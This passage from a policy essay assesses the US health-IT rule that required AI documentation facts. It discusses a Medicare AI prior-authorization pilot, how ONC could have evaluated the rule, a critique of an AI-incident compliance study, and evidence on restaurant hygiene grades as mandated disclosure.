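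Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their contracts, which is sensible for a large chain, but smaller hospitals may struggle to do it. Gayed (2026) reports in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter, that small and rural providers were the most worried about losing the security criteria because they had the least power to get the same features by contract. They have just as little power when they ask for AI documentation.

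Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, shows what a powerful buyer can learn by checking. It is running a pilot in six states in which AI companies help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, the government sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 58% of them, bringing the total to 84%. The 58% is a measurement from use that no description of the model could have supplied, though it isn't an error rate, since a system may be designed to pass doubtful cases to a person. The public learned of it only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued for the records.

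### How ONC could have tested the rule

ONC set every developer the same documentation deadline, 31 December 2024. It had an unusual opportunity to evaluate documentation, because it could have staggered the roll-out in random order.

The agency would have needed a decision to measure as well as page openings. A good candidate is whether a hospital tests a new tool on its own patients before relying on it. Suppose 61% of hospitals do so without the facts, as in the 2023 survey, and ONC wanted to be able to detect a rise to 71%. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of hospitals in each group would be:

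n = 7.84 × (0.61 × 0.39 + 0.71 × 0.29) / 0.10² ≈ 348

Hospitals in a chain often buy software together, so the required sample would be larger. If each chain has five hospitals and the correlation between them is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and each group would need 209 chains. Few research teams could organise a study of that size, but the agency that certifies the software could.

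The evaluation should also have recorded which tools hospitals rejected, which alert settings they changed, and how much developers spent producing the facts, separately from their other certification costs. To test the promised savings on sepsis, researchers would then have had to track each hospital's missed sepsis cases and false alarms. ONC could have stated in advance what result after, say, three years would justify keeping the duties.

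The repeal gives researchers a second, weaker chance to study how documentation affects customers. Some developers will probably keep publishing the facts after 28 December and others will stop. Researchers could compare how the two groups' customers choose and test tools, if they record what those customers do before that date. The comparison won't be entirely fair, because developers that keep publishing may also have better tools or more demanding customers.

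### What 480 incidents can show

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) started with harms and looked back for signs of good management. They took 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, kept those from 2020 onwards, and removed scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases that didn't fit, which left 480 incidents. They then used a program to search the reports for evidence that the organisations had met various requirements of the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and the GDPR (the EU's data protection law).

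Organisations' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456. Of the internally detected incidents, 87.5% (21 of 24) showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's article on monitoring after release, compared with 5.3% (24 of 456) of the rest. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal monitoring plausibly contributes directly to better compliance.

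However, the method produces much of the gap by itself. To decide whether an incident showed evidence of monitoring, the program checked for related keywords and how the incident had come to light. Incidents found by the organisation's monitoring should therefore always count as showing evidence of it. The program failed to count three of them, which suggests that the coding contains errors.

Keywords are a likely source of such mistakes. A news story that quotes a critic saying a company "had no monitoring" contains the keyword "monitoring", while a story about a careful company may not. Mumtaz and colleagues list a comparison with experts' judgements as future work.

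The study, published in May 2026, classes 77.1% of the incidents as "non-compliant" under the monitoring article. None of these organisations had broken the article, though, because it only began to apply in August.

Incidents that never became public could change the findings most. When a company's monitoring catches a fault and its engineers fix it quickly, journalists usually have nothing to report. Outsiders tend to hear about faults found internally when the company describes them, as Anthropic did with its routing bug, and a company that publishes such an account is likely to mention its monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably misses incidents that companies resolved quietly, and that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways.

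In places, Mumtaz and colleagues count documents as missing because they saw no public sign of them. They list data protection impact assessments, which the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data, as "99.6% absent", but companies don't have to publish these assessments, and news reports would rarely mention them. ONC similarly concluded that the cards had no value because it saw no public sign that anyone used them.

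The study better supports a more modest claim, that a developer loses a useful source of information when it makes it hard for outsiders to report problems. Outsiders found nearly all the publicly known failures, though their share of all failures is probably lower than 95%, because the total leaves out those that were fixed quietly.

### Restaurant grades and the case against mandated disclosure

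Some disclosure rules outside AI are old enough that researchers have tested their effects and then re-examined those tests. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. An inspector scores the kitchen out of 100, and the restaurant displays an A for 90 or more, a B for a score in the 80s or a C for one in the 70s. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. They concluded that restaurants had become cleaner, because customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall in admissions.

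Restaurant hygiene grading was for years a favourite example of disclosure that protects people from harm. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the evidence with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. When they applied the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. The original evidence therefore doesn't show that grading reduced illness, though this doesn't prove that grades have no effect on health.

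A simple grade is also of little use if inspectors give everyone the same one or if it changes at random. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Daniel Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and that a New York restaurant's score poorly predicted its next one.

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue more broadly that a disclosure mandate works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies present them well, and people read, understand and use them. They argue that people receive far too many disclosures to do this, and often don't want to study the decision at all. Legislators keep adding more because disclosure costs the government little and is hard to oppose. This argument fits a doctor who never opens a model card better than it fits a purchasing committee, which buys only a handful of tools a year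 and whose members are paid to read about them.

Hygiene grades avoid several of these problems, which may be why customers and restaurants responded to them. The 31 facts had few of these advantages.

| | Los Angeles hygiene grade | The 31 facts in US health software |
|---|---|---|
| What the reader gets | One letter | A long list, partly technical |
| When the reader sees it | At the door, before choosing | In the software, often after the hospital has bought it |
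| Who does the measuring | A public inspector | Mainly the developer |
| What the reader can do | Eat somewhere else | A doctor can distrust an alert; only the committee can refuse the tool |

The timing would have been the easiest to fix. ONC could have required developers to send every prospective customer the facts along with the price, while the hospital could still choose another supplier. An independent check would have cost more, but the Michigan study suggests it would also have been more useful.

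A single letter grade, like a restaurant's hygiene rating, probably wouldn't work for a sepsis tool, because the same tool can do well at one hospital and badly at the next. A closer equivalent would be two numbers on the first page of the supplier's offer: the share of sepsis cases the tool misses and the number of false alarms for each correct one. An independent tester would measure both on the buyer's own past patients. Small hospitals could share the cost of a tester, provided each still got its own two numbers.
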